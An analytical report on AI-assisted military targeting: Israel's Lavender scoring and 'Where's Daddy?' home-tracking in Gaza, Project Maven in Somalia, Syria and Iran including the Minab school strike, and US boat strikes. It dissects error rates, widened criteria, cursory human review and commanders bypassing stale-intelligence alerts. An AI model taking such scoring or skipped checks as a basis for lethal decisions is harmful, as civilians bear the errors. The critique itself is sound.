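According to the officers, Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100. The score estimated how likely a person was to be active in the military wing of Hamas, which governed Gaza, or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, or 1.6% of the population.

The army had plenty of data for this. Israel's intelligence network in Gaza is one of the densest in any modern conflict zone, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) lists phone locations, payment records, surveillance video and family relations among the data sources.

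The officers gave few details of the features Lavender used. The closest thing to a list is in *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote under a pen name. The book explains how to build a similar machine, and its examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In the design it describes, people choose the first features and the software later finds more by itself.

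If Lavender used features like these, the war would have made some of them less reliable. The fighting displaced almost the entire population, and one officer said that in wartime Palestinians "change phones all the time". Civilians would therefore have looked more like the militants in the training data.

Rehak, a computer scientist, describes the method as positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers give the software a small set of confirmed militants and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The software scores everyone by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants. Engineers who use this method don't have to prove that anyone is a civilian, but they have no confirmed civilians on whom to measure a false positive rate.

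The method works well only if the known militants resemble the unknown ones. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The software may therefore have learned mostly from men who were more prominent than those the army wanted it to find.

Some of the labels were doubtful too. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Even if one thought these people deserved to die, he said, training on their communications made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians by mistake. The NSA took a similar risk when it labeled phone numbers as couriers' because they came from reports containing the word "courier".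 Only one source described Lavender's training data this way, but others said the system did mark police officers and civil defence workers, as one would expect from his account.

### Junior operatives become targets

In earlier wars, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom it could kill at home even if civilians were there. An officer first had to cross-check evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army made every member of the military wing a human target, whatever his rank.

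That policy change did not in itself replace membership with a proxy, but it required the army to identify tens of thousands of men, many of whom it had never tracked. The army already had a tool, Lavender, that might do so. In a 2023 lecture, "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, said a machine of this kind had helped to find Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021. At the start of the war, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks later, after staff had checked a sample of its results, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

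Some officers defended the decision. One argued that verifying the information was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He had a point, since software applies the same test to everyone on a given day and grieving officers might not. But under this policy the army did the least checking on lower-ranking targets, who were also the men it knew least about.

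Three officers said that the army attacked junior operatives only with unguided bombs, which could bring down a whole building, to save its more expensive ones. One source said that the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative in the first weeks, while another put the limit at 15. B. said that the limit later fell to five, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and then rose again. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the American war against ISIS, said that the limit in that war was typically zero for a low-level commander.

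### Pressure for more targets

The demand for targets came partly from the top of the government. Ben Daniel (2026) recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi said the army had not approved that many. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu replied, according to the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. "Bring down buildings."

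B. described similar pressure on the people using Lavender. "They really shouted at us," he said. On days when nobody was left with a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The two accounts are consistent, but neither shows that the cabinet's demands caused a particular change in the threshold.

A man who scored just below the usual cut-off might be safe on a day with plenty of targets and in danger the next, when there were fewer, even though neither the evidence about him nor the official criterion, membership of the military wing, had changed.

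The list also grew when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly. Lavender then listed police officers and civil defence workers, B. said, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs." The figure of 37,000 therefore depended on how broadly the army defined the term when the list was longest, so it is a poor estimate of how many fighters Hamas had. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, a young soldier describes the goal as "quantity, not quality", according to Ara.

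Ben Daniel argues that the government wanted more destruction than the army's existing procedures could sustain, and that AI helped the army meet that demand. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in 2014.

But the army had attacked about 750 targets a day in the first two days, well before it approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Lavender probably mattered less for starting the bombardment than for supplying new targets once the prepared ones ran out. The total of 15,000 also includes buildings, for which the army had another system, the Gospel. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Gospel as generating lists of structures to attack, whereas Lavender rates people.

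### What the 10% error rate measured

Before the army approved Lavender's automatic use, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army accepted the 10% error rate. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one officer said. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 who were wrongly marked.

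The sample measured the precision of Lavender's list, but Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* calls the 10% figure a false positive rate. A 10% false positive rate would mean that Lavender had flagged 10% of the people in Gaza who were not militants, which would have put more than 200,000 names on its list. With 3,700 errors in a population of 2.3 million, the false positive rate would have been only about 0.16%.

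The sample was large enough to give a reasonable estimate. If the staff checked 300 people, for instance, chance would probably have shifted the result by no more than three or four percentage points. The greater uncertainty is about what they counted as correct.

The staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which was a government as well as an armed group. One source asked whether "operative" covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had since left. Elsewhere, +972 Magazine describes the 10% as people who were not in the military wing at all, which implies a stricter test. The training data apparently included civil defence workers as positive examples. If the staff also counted them as correct identifications, fewer than 90% of the people on the list were fighters.

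The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 people scored above that threshold and 90% of them were militants. The army then lowers the threshold, adding 17,000 people, of whom 60% are militants. Precision across the whole list falls to 76%. On a day when officers have run out of higher-scoring targets, they choose only from the added names. Four in ten of those people are not militants, compared with one in ten in the original test.

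Manual checking could also miss errors, because staff may have relied on the same surveillance data that Lavender used. If a database linked a phone to the wrong man, the mistake would affect both his file and his score, and an analyst who compared them would find that they agreed.

Even an accurate precision figure would cover only the people on the list, not everyone who was killed. A., another of the officers, gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians inside. If Lavender had identified the operative correctly and a bomb killed everyone in the house, ten of the eleven dead would still be civilians.

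### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

At first, B. said, officers checked the machine's output for mistakes. Later, "we only checked that [the target] was a man," which an officer could usually tell from the person's voice. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a female target was a mistake.

B. spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, while at an hour each it would take more than 4,600.

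The check could reveal that a woman was using the phone, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a male nurse or police officer. If ten of every hundred names were wrong and two of those ten belonged to women, removing those two would raise precision only from 90% to about 92%. American forces had also treated being male as a sign of being an enemy, but they specified men of military age. One of the Israeli sources said that Lavender marked some minors. He explained that operatives were normally over 17, "but that was not a condition."

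According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man." Someone who acquires an operative's old phone may inherit its history of calls and contacts, and so get a high score. But the army can also follow a phone to the wrong man when the score is right, as could happen in Afghanistan. If a fighter has lent his phone to his brother, the tracking software follows the brother home, an officer hears a male voice, and the air force bombs the brother and his family. A more accurate score would not prevent this, and the army would not have discovered the problem by checking whether a sample of names on the list belonged to Hamas members, because the fighter's name was correct.

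The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also reports a 20-second decision review, called "time constrained target", though this may have been a different stage of the process. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News that such a short check made meaningful human input nearly impossible (Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*).

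Senior officers were not necessarily in a better position to catch mistakes. A former senior military official quoted by NZ Herald said that intelligence reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI. An internal audit had found that some of the army's systems for processing Arabic got important slang wrong. A commander who did not know that software had produced a finding could hardly allow for such errors.

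### "Where's Daddy?" and the family home

The army needed other systems to locate the people Lavender scored. Hamas's senior commanders often hid in tunnels, but almost everyone in Gaza had a house, and the army's surveillance systems could automatically link people to their homes. "Where's Daddy?", one of several tracking programs, alerted an officer when a target entered his family's house. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

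"It's much easier to bomb a family's home," A. said. According to him, the army did this "as a first option", usually at night, when whole families were there. Several sources distinguished these strikes from attacks on militants fighting from civilian buildings, since nobody was carrying out military activity in these houses. The army targeted the men for their supposed membership of an armed group, but it bombed them at home largely because its software could find them there.

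The evidence that a man was at home could be slight. Officers in *NAZA* said that overhearing "daddy's home" through a child's phone was reason enough to bomb (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Reuters). The phrase is fairly good evidence that a father has just come in, but it also suggests that his child is in the house.

An alert could also be out of date by the time a bomb fell. The 2024 investigation found that on several occasions the target was not inside, and officers did not know because they had not checked in real time. Abraham and Szor's *‘NAZA’* (+972 Magazine, 2026) reports that this happened "in many cases", though neither account gives a rate.

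The list of people to track widened as well. In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand targets whom the army had selected for their military role or actions, including members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that "in the end it was everyone" marked by Lavender. Another recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative in a single day because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he considered this "a serious decision" and said that senior levels of the army did not make such decisions.

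The officers' accounts of the timing don't fully agree. E., an intelligence source, said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save munitions. But the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and another source said the tracking list was expanded a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Officers in different units may have seen different parts of the campaign. By April 2024, sources said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure. Its tracking also worked less well by then, because the war had displaced most people from the houses in its databases.

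UN figures for the first month are consistent with a policy of bombing homes. More than half of the dead, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families. But these figures do not show how many died because of Lavender, since a family could also have died in an attack on a senior commander next door or on a building that the Gospel had marked.

Individual cases are no easier to trace. The National investigated a strike in Al Faluja, in northern Gaza, in May 2024 that killed two young men and five members of the Obeid family (a couple and three of their daughters). A neighbour later told the couple's surviving son, Mohsen, that he had seen the two men, "presumably from the resistance", enter the house. The newspaper inferred that AI had almost certainly given them a high "suspicion score". If the neighbour was right about the men, any such score was correct, and the family died because the men had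 entered the house.

### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the magazine in 2024 that it had no kill list of this kind. It called its AI systems "auxiliary tools" and said that an analyst had to verify independently that each target was legitimate. In September 2026, after the film *NAZA* premiered, the IDF said that only human personnel select and approve strikes, and that nobody could verify whether the film's anonymous witnesses had served in the military. In a longer reply on 1 October, it described Lavender as "a database that assists intelligence analysts" and not a database of targets approved for attack (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*).

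| Question | Officers' account | Military's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did Lavender produce? | Lists that officers could adopt automatically | Information to assist analysts |
| Who checked that the target was a militant? | An officer confirmed only that he was male | An analyst examined each target independently |
| How many civilian deaths did the army allow? | A fixed number for each junior operative, at times 15 or 20 | Directives never authorised a fixed number automatically |

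Some of the military's statements are compatible with what the officers described. Human personnel are still selecting the targets even if an officer approves each name in 20 seconds. A name on Lavender's list was also not yet approved for attack, because someone still had to check the target's sex and estimate how many civilians would die. Several points in the October reply concern what "binding IDF directives" permit, whereas the officers described what people did. The two accounts do contradict each other on whether an analyst examined the intelligence on each man. Logs of which files analysts opened, and for how long, could settle this, but the military's statements include none.

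The IDF also argues that people in intelligence roles usually know only the early stages of a strike, because operational staff plan and approve it. This is a good reason to treat the officers' accounts of final approvals with caution. But the IDF says in the same reply that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets, which is the work the officers described. At least two of them, A. and B., had also served in target operation rooms.

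*NAZA* adds testimony from 24 soldiers, but it doesn't independently confirm the 2024 report, because Abraham worked on both and the directors had used some of the film's interviews in their earlier articles. The Israeli officers' publications support the report better. In his lecture, Colonel Yoav described a machine that ranked people by their likeness to known militants. His team then chose the threshold for an attack, though he stressed that "people of flesh and blood" made the final decisions. The book and the lecture don't show how carefully officers reviewed the results after October 2023.

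The military told the Washington Post, in a statement quoted by Slashdot, that if anything its tools had "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". This could be true of individual strikes even if the tools increased total deaths. Ben Daniel argues that greater precision became a reason to attack more often. If software halves civilian deaths per strike but allows four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians will die.

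The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that Abraham's 2024 report repeatedly describes an estimate of civilian harm as a condition for attacking. B. said that permission to bomb was "subject to an examination of collateral damage", and his complaint about the limit of five suggests that the estimates sometimes prevented strikes. But the estimates could not correct a mistake about the target himself. If Lavender had wrongly marked a civilian as a militant, officers would include his family in the estimate of civilian deaths but not him.

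## Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and Iran

Lavender scored people from records of their lives. Project Maven, the best-known American targeting software, began in 2017 with the narrower task of finding objects in drone video. American forces brought it to Somalia that December and were using it in Syria during a raid in 2019. By 2026 it had come to propose targets, and the military used it to plan the bombing of Iran. On the first day of that war, a missile strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

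### From finding objects to proposing targets

The oldest part of Maven is computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Engineers train a model on footage in which people have marked objects such as vehicles, and the model then marks similar shapes in new footage. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's first models learned from thousands of hours of drone video of Somalia. Google, the Pentagon's first technology partner on the project, withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

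According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the early models' accuracy at detecting objects was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the training footage came from there. They also don't distinguish missed objects from false alarms. Missing most trucks does little harm if analysts keep watching the video themselves, but detecting a weapon where there is none could lead to an attack.

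Even a perfect detector would show only that a vehicle was on a road. Someone would still have to infer whether the people inside were fighters, using the same sort of evidence that analysts used in Pakistan and Kabul.

The newer part of Maven is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and written reports on one shared display. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes officers planning strikes by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The system can suggest targets, rank them and help choose munitions. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. In 2026 the US deputy defense secretary wrote that the system would become a "program of record", which secures its use across the military.

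### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were fighting the armed group al-Shabaab. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there, presumably meaning risks to the programme, since a mistaken strike is as deadly in Somalia as anywhere else.

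Airwars and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's investigation on 18 November 2026. It uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the table adds deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
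| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. On that basis, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the additional strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike.

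The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians. Thirteen would have matched the later rate, so the difference is about four incidents in two years, which chance could easily produce.

The comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from that of other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, which had required near certainty about the target and the absence of civilian harm. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks, and private contractors took on more of the work. Looser rules would tend to increase both the number of strikes and the number of civilians killed in each. Maven could also have increased the number of strikes, because it was meant to help the military find more targets and attack them faster,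 but it could have either raised or lowered the number of deaths per strike.

Isolating Maven's effect would require comparing strikes that used it with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not. Researchers can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept's version of the investigation, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. That conclusion is sound, but the totals would look the same if Maven had prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more. A Palantir spokesperson told the two organisations that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. The Pentagon's records of which strikes used Maven would also be the best way to test that claim.

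Changes in how the deaths were recorded may also be a problem. Airwars took much of its information on strikes before 2019 from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the people collecting the data changed partway through the later period. The official figures are far too small to reveal a trend. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. By that count, civilian casualties rose from zero in the two years before Maven to two in the two years after.

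### The vehicle near the Baghdadi raid

One attack in Syria shows more directly how detection software can contribute to a mistake. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home from an olive press where all three worked.

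Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as the one carrying Barakat. The attack killed both of his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and the partial use of his left hand. "I was just trying to escape death," he told NPR. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

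The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but it could not establish who was inside. The commander made the decision to attack. But if the observers had missed the vehicle, the attack probably would not have happened without Maven.

A detector can therefore lead to more mistaken attacks without changing the criterion or making anyone's judgement worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that commanders wrongly take the occupants of one vehicle in twenty for fighters. On average, they will make one such mistake if observers notice 20 vehicles, and five if software finds 100. The effect depends heavily on how people use the detector, which could also save lives if a commander used it to look for civilian traffic before an attack.

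### The strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, heard the news and started calling parents to collect their children. Witnesses said the first missile hit at about 11:20. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal then moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and a second missile hit that part of the building.

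The number of missiles is uncertain. Airwars (2026) concludes that at least two hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Abdollah Karyanipak, who was waiting outside for his two sons, both of whom died, told The Washington Post that he heard three or four large explosions (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

Early reports gave higher death tolls than later investigations support. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, while other reports gave 168 as the total. In April the county prosecutor revised the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars searched for independent evidence of each death. Its record, last updated on 8 October 2026, names at least 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Boys studied on the ground floor of Shajareh Tayyebeh, though many reports call it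 a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead pupils.

The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is strong. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has them. An initial American inquiry also pointed to US forces. President Trump suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have fired the missile.

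### A label that went out of date

The school building had once been part of the base, which belongs to the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. The Washington Post found a wall between them from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

The US military's main list of potential targets did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the list as a database in which each location has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026), the DIA's coding still labelled the school building a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, which was running the war. A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the military had identified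 the building as a factory, but later reports describe the listed site as a naval facility.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found. At least one American analyst recorded in a digital intelligence tool in 2019 that the site appeared to have become a school, but the tool was not connected to the target database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

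The Decoder also cites a report that the satellite imagery used for the strike was seven years old. A picture from 2019 would have shown the wall and the play area, so the age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. Albergotti writes that reviewers would have had little reason to question the site unless they compared new images with older ones. Someone who expected to see a naval base might assume a new wall was part of it.

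Minab therefore differs from the cases in Pakistan and Gaza. The criterion was an enemy military site throughout, and nobody widened it to include schools or replaced it with a sign that was easier to observe. The label was probably correct when someone entered it, but it became wrong when the building changed and nobody updated the entry.

Stale labels can reduce precision even if the criterion and the threshold stay the same. To use invented figures again, suppose a list contains 1,000 correctly labelled military buildings, and 1% of those still in military use become civilian each year. If nobody updates the list, about 96 of the buildings will be civilian after ten years, and precision will have fallen from 100% to about 90%. If each label had an expiry date, someone would have to check it before the errors built up.

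### The warnings to recheck

The military had a partial safeguard of this kind. In July 2026, CNN reported that the platform staff used to develop targets displayed alerts when intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking. Three sources said that senior commanders had bypassed the alerts for targets in Iran, including the school. Two of them said the reason was "expediency". According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), the commanders did not want to significantly delay supplying target lists at the start of the war.

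If the sources are right, this decision lowered the standard for how recent the evidence had to be. It would have affected every old entry on the list, whether the building was a school or a missile store. The New Arab, which published *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), asked Central Command about CNN's account but received no response.

Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

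Time pressure is a weaker excuse here than it was in Kabul, where the strike cell feared losing a moving car. The school had stood in the same place for years, and the government had spent weeks planning the war. But the list was long, and planners added hundreds of locations to it in the final weeks. Someone familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume of data could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command.

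### The dispute over AI's part

People began to suspect AI soon after the strike, partly because the military had used so much of it. The Washington Post reported that during the planning, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven and Claude together proposed about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in the war.

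Some officials told The New York Times that the mistake was probably ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and that he would be surprised if the site "wasn't already on a target list". Albergotti's sources said that a fixed site like this would have come from a list compiled by people, since the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They also thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

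Given these arguments, AI probably didn't create the wrong label, but Maven may still have helped turn an old entry into a target for the first day. If a database labels a school as a naval facility, software that ranks sites by those labels will treat it as one. No public evidence shows whether Maven suggested or ranked this building. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said only that humans always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

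AI could also have contributed by speeding up the campaign. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, less than two weeks into the war, an average of more than 450 a day. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have been rechecked because of the speed and scale of the operation. Software that produces target lists faster than analysts can verify them makes it tempting to skip checks. But CNN's sources attributed the decision to bypass the warnings to commanders who wanted targets quickly, and commanders can feel that urgency even without such software.

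Some targeting experts hope more automation would prevent such errors, for instance by comparing the database with Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. Such a check might well have found the school, but an analyst had already found it in 2019, and the targeting platform had already produced warnings about old intelligence. Another alert would have helped only if it had reached the database and been harder for commanders to bypass than those warnings.

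Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, held the military responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

### The state of the inquiry

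Central Command completed two stages of its normal damage assessment within a week of the strike, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, by early July, Central Command had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts usually study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims of success and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the case needed a more thorough inquiry.

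A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command kept the report and, according to Cohen's sources, let only a few officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. American forces were still bombing Iran, so officers choosing new targets could not use that information to avoid the same mistake. The official said the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

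In May, Cooper said that the inquiry was nearly finished and had been "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). Satellite images show a wall and separate entrances, which fit poorly with that description. Experts told The Washington Post that the school would not have been a lawful target even if it had been inside the larger compound.

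In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon released the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). On 13 July, 25 senators demanded the full report within a week, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Trump told Fox News that month that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

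In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported, citing officials involved in the investigation, that US officials had known within hours that their own forces were responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but its account is broadly consistent with CNN's, in which one source said American officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

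## The boat strikes in the Caribbean and Pacific

Since 2 September 2025, American forces have attacked small boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, often without knowing the names of the people on board. The government says these boats smuggle drugs for terrorist groups. The campaign is a useful test of how far targeting criteria can widen without an automated classifier, because people wrote the loosest terms of the criteria and there is no public evidence that software scored the men who were killed.

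By 14 July 2026 the military had announced 63 attacks on 67 boats, 44 of them in the eastern Pacific, and 221 deaths. These figures come from *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for WOLA, an advocacy group that wants the strikes to stop. The Pentagon ended the operation, called Southern Spear, in early August. Its replacement, Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere, soon attacked boats too, and killed four people on 25 August, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, August 25, 2026* (2026).

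A strike on 30 November was the 73rd the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). A strike on 5 December would be the 74th by that count. It brought the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026), although the news agency UPI had already counted 249 before that strike. These totals depend on what the military chooses to announce. Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America, told the Pentagon's inspector general that it could not release a full account of its strikes.

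### "Reasonable certainty" about adult males

In August 2025 Hegseth signed an order directing special operations forces to sink suspected smuggling boats, destroy their cargo and kill their crews, officials told The Intercept (2025). The Washington Post, as quoted by Isacson and Walsh, reported that the order requires only "reasonable certainty" that the adult males on board are members or affiliates of a "designated terrorist organization," and does not require anyone to identify the people on board. The administration keeps its list of these groups secret, but Isacson and Walsh put the number at 24.

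Isacson and Walsh point out that "reasonable certainty" is a lower standard than the "near certainty" Obama required for strikes outside war zones. The military had also used "reasonable certainty" in its war against ISIS, but there officers had to be reasonably certain that a target performed a function for the group. The larger change is that they must now be reasonably certain of a target's affiliation with a cartel instead. An officer could be completely sure that a man was affiliated and still have no idea whether he did anything for the cartel. A former official who had read the order told the Post that such loose definitions made the guidelines "basically meaningless".

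General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, described a stricter test to Congress in March 2026. According to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), he said the military chose targets by their specific activity and by whether the people on board were members of a listed group. Southern Command has said that listing a group allows strikes on its "members, affiliates, and vessels", so Donovan may have been counting affiliates as members.

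### The administration's case

The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with the listed groups and that the president can use force against them in self-defence. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* reports that a classified Justice Department opinion treats the drugs as lawful military targets because they earn money for the cartels. NATO made a similar argument for attacking drug networks that financed the Taliban, but it was already fighting a war in Afghanistan. Many experts in the law of war say there is no armed conflict with the cartels, and regard the crews as civilians whom the United States should arrest.

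Officials also defend how they choose targets. At a Senate hearing on 2 June 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a legal officer had to rule on every strike, according to PBS's *Fact-checking U.S. military boat strikes in the Caribbean and Pacific*. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first strike, told senators that the campaign used procedures developed over 25 years of "persona targeting", or attacks on people. Southern Command says everyone it has killed was "an affiliated member" of a listed group and was moving illicit material along a known trafficking route.

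Some of the campaign's critics accept part of that account. Most of the officials and lawmakers who spoke to The Intercept after briefings believed that the targeted boats were involved in illicit trafficking rather than just fishing. They added that nobody could be certain who or what was on a boat without stopping and searching it.

### How far an affiliation can reach

After the first strike, which killed 11 people, Trump said that the dead were "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. According to Just Security, the administration's report to Congress described the boat only as "affiliated with" a listed group, and did not name the group or allege that there were drugs on board. In later classified briefings, the military said that only one of the 11 was a member of a listed group and that the other ten were affiliates, two officials told The Intercept.

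The two officials found the military's explanation of "affiliate" vague, but thought little more than a conversation with a member might qualify someone. After a briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs said an affiliate could be "as much as three hops away" from a listed group. A man might qualify because he knew someone who knew someone who knew a member. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said the briefers had not explained the upper or lower limits of the term.

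Three steps can include a large number of people. Suppose a gang member has 20 contacts, and each person in the chain has 19 more whom nobody else shares. Then 20 people are one step away, 380 are two steps away and 7,220 are three steps away, for a total of 7,620. Real contacts overlap, so the number would be smaller, but in a small port where a gang controls much of the work, three steps could still include most of the adult men.

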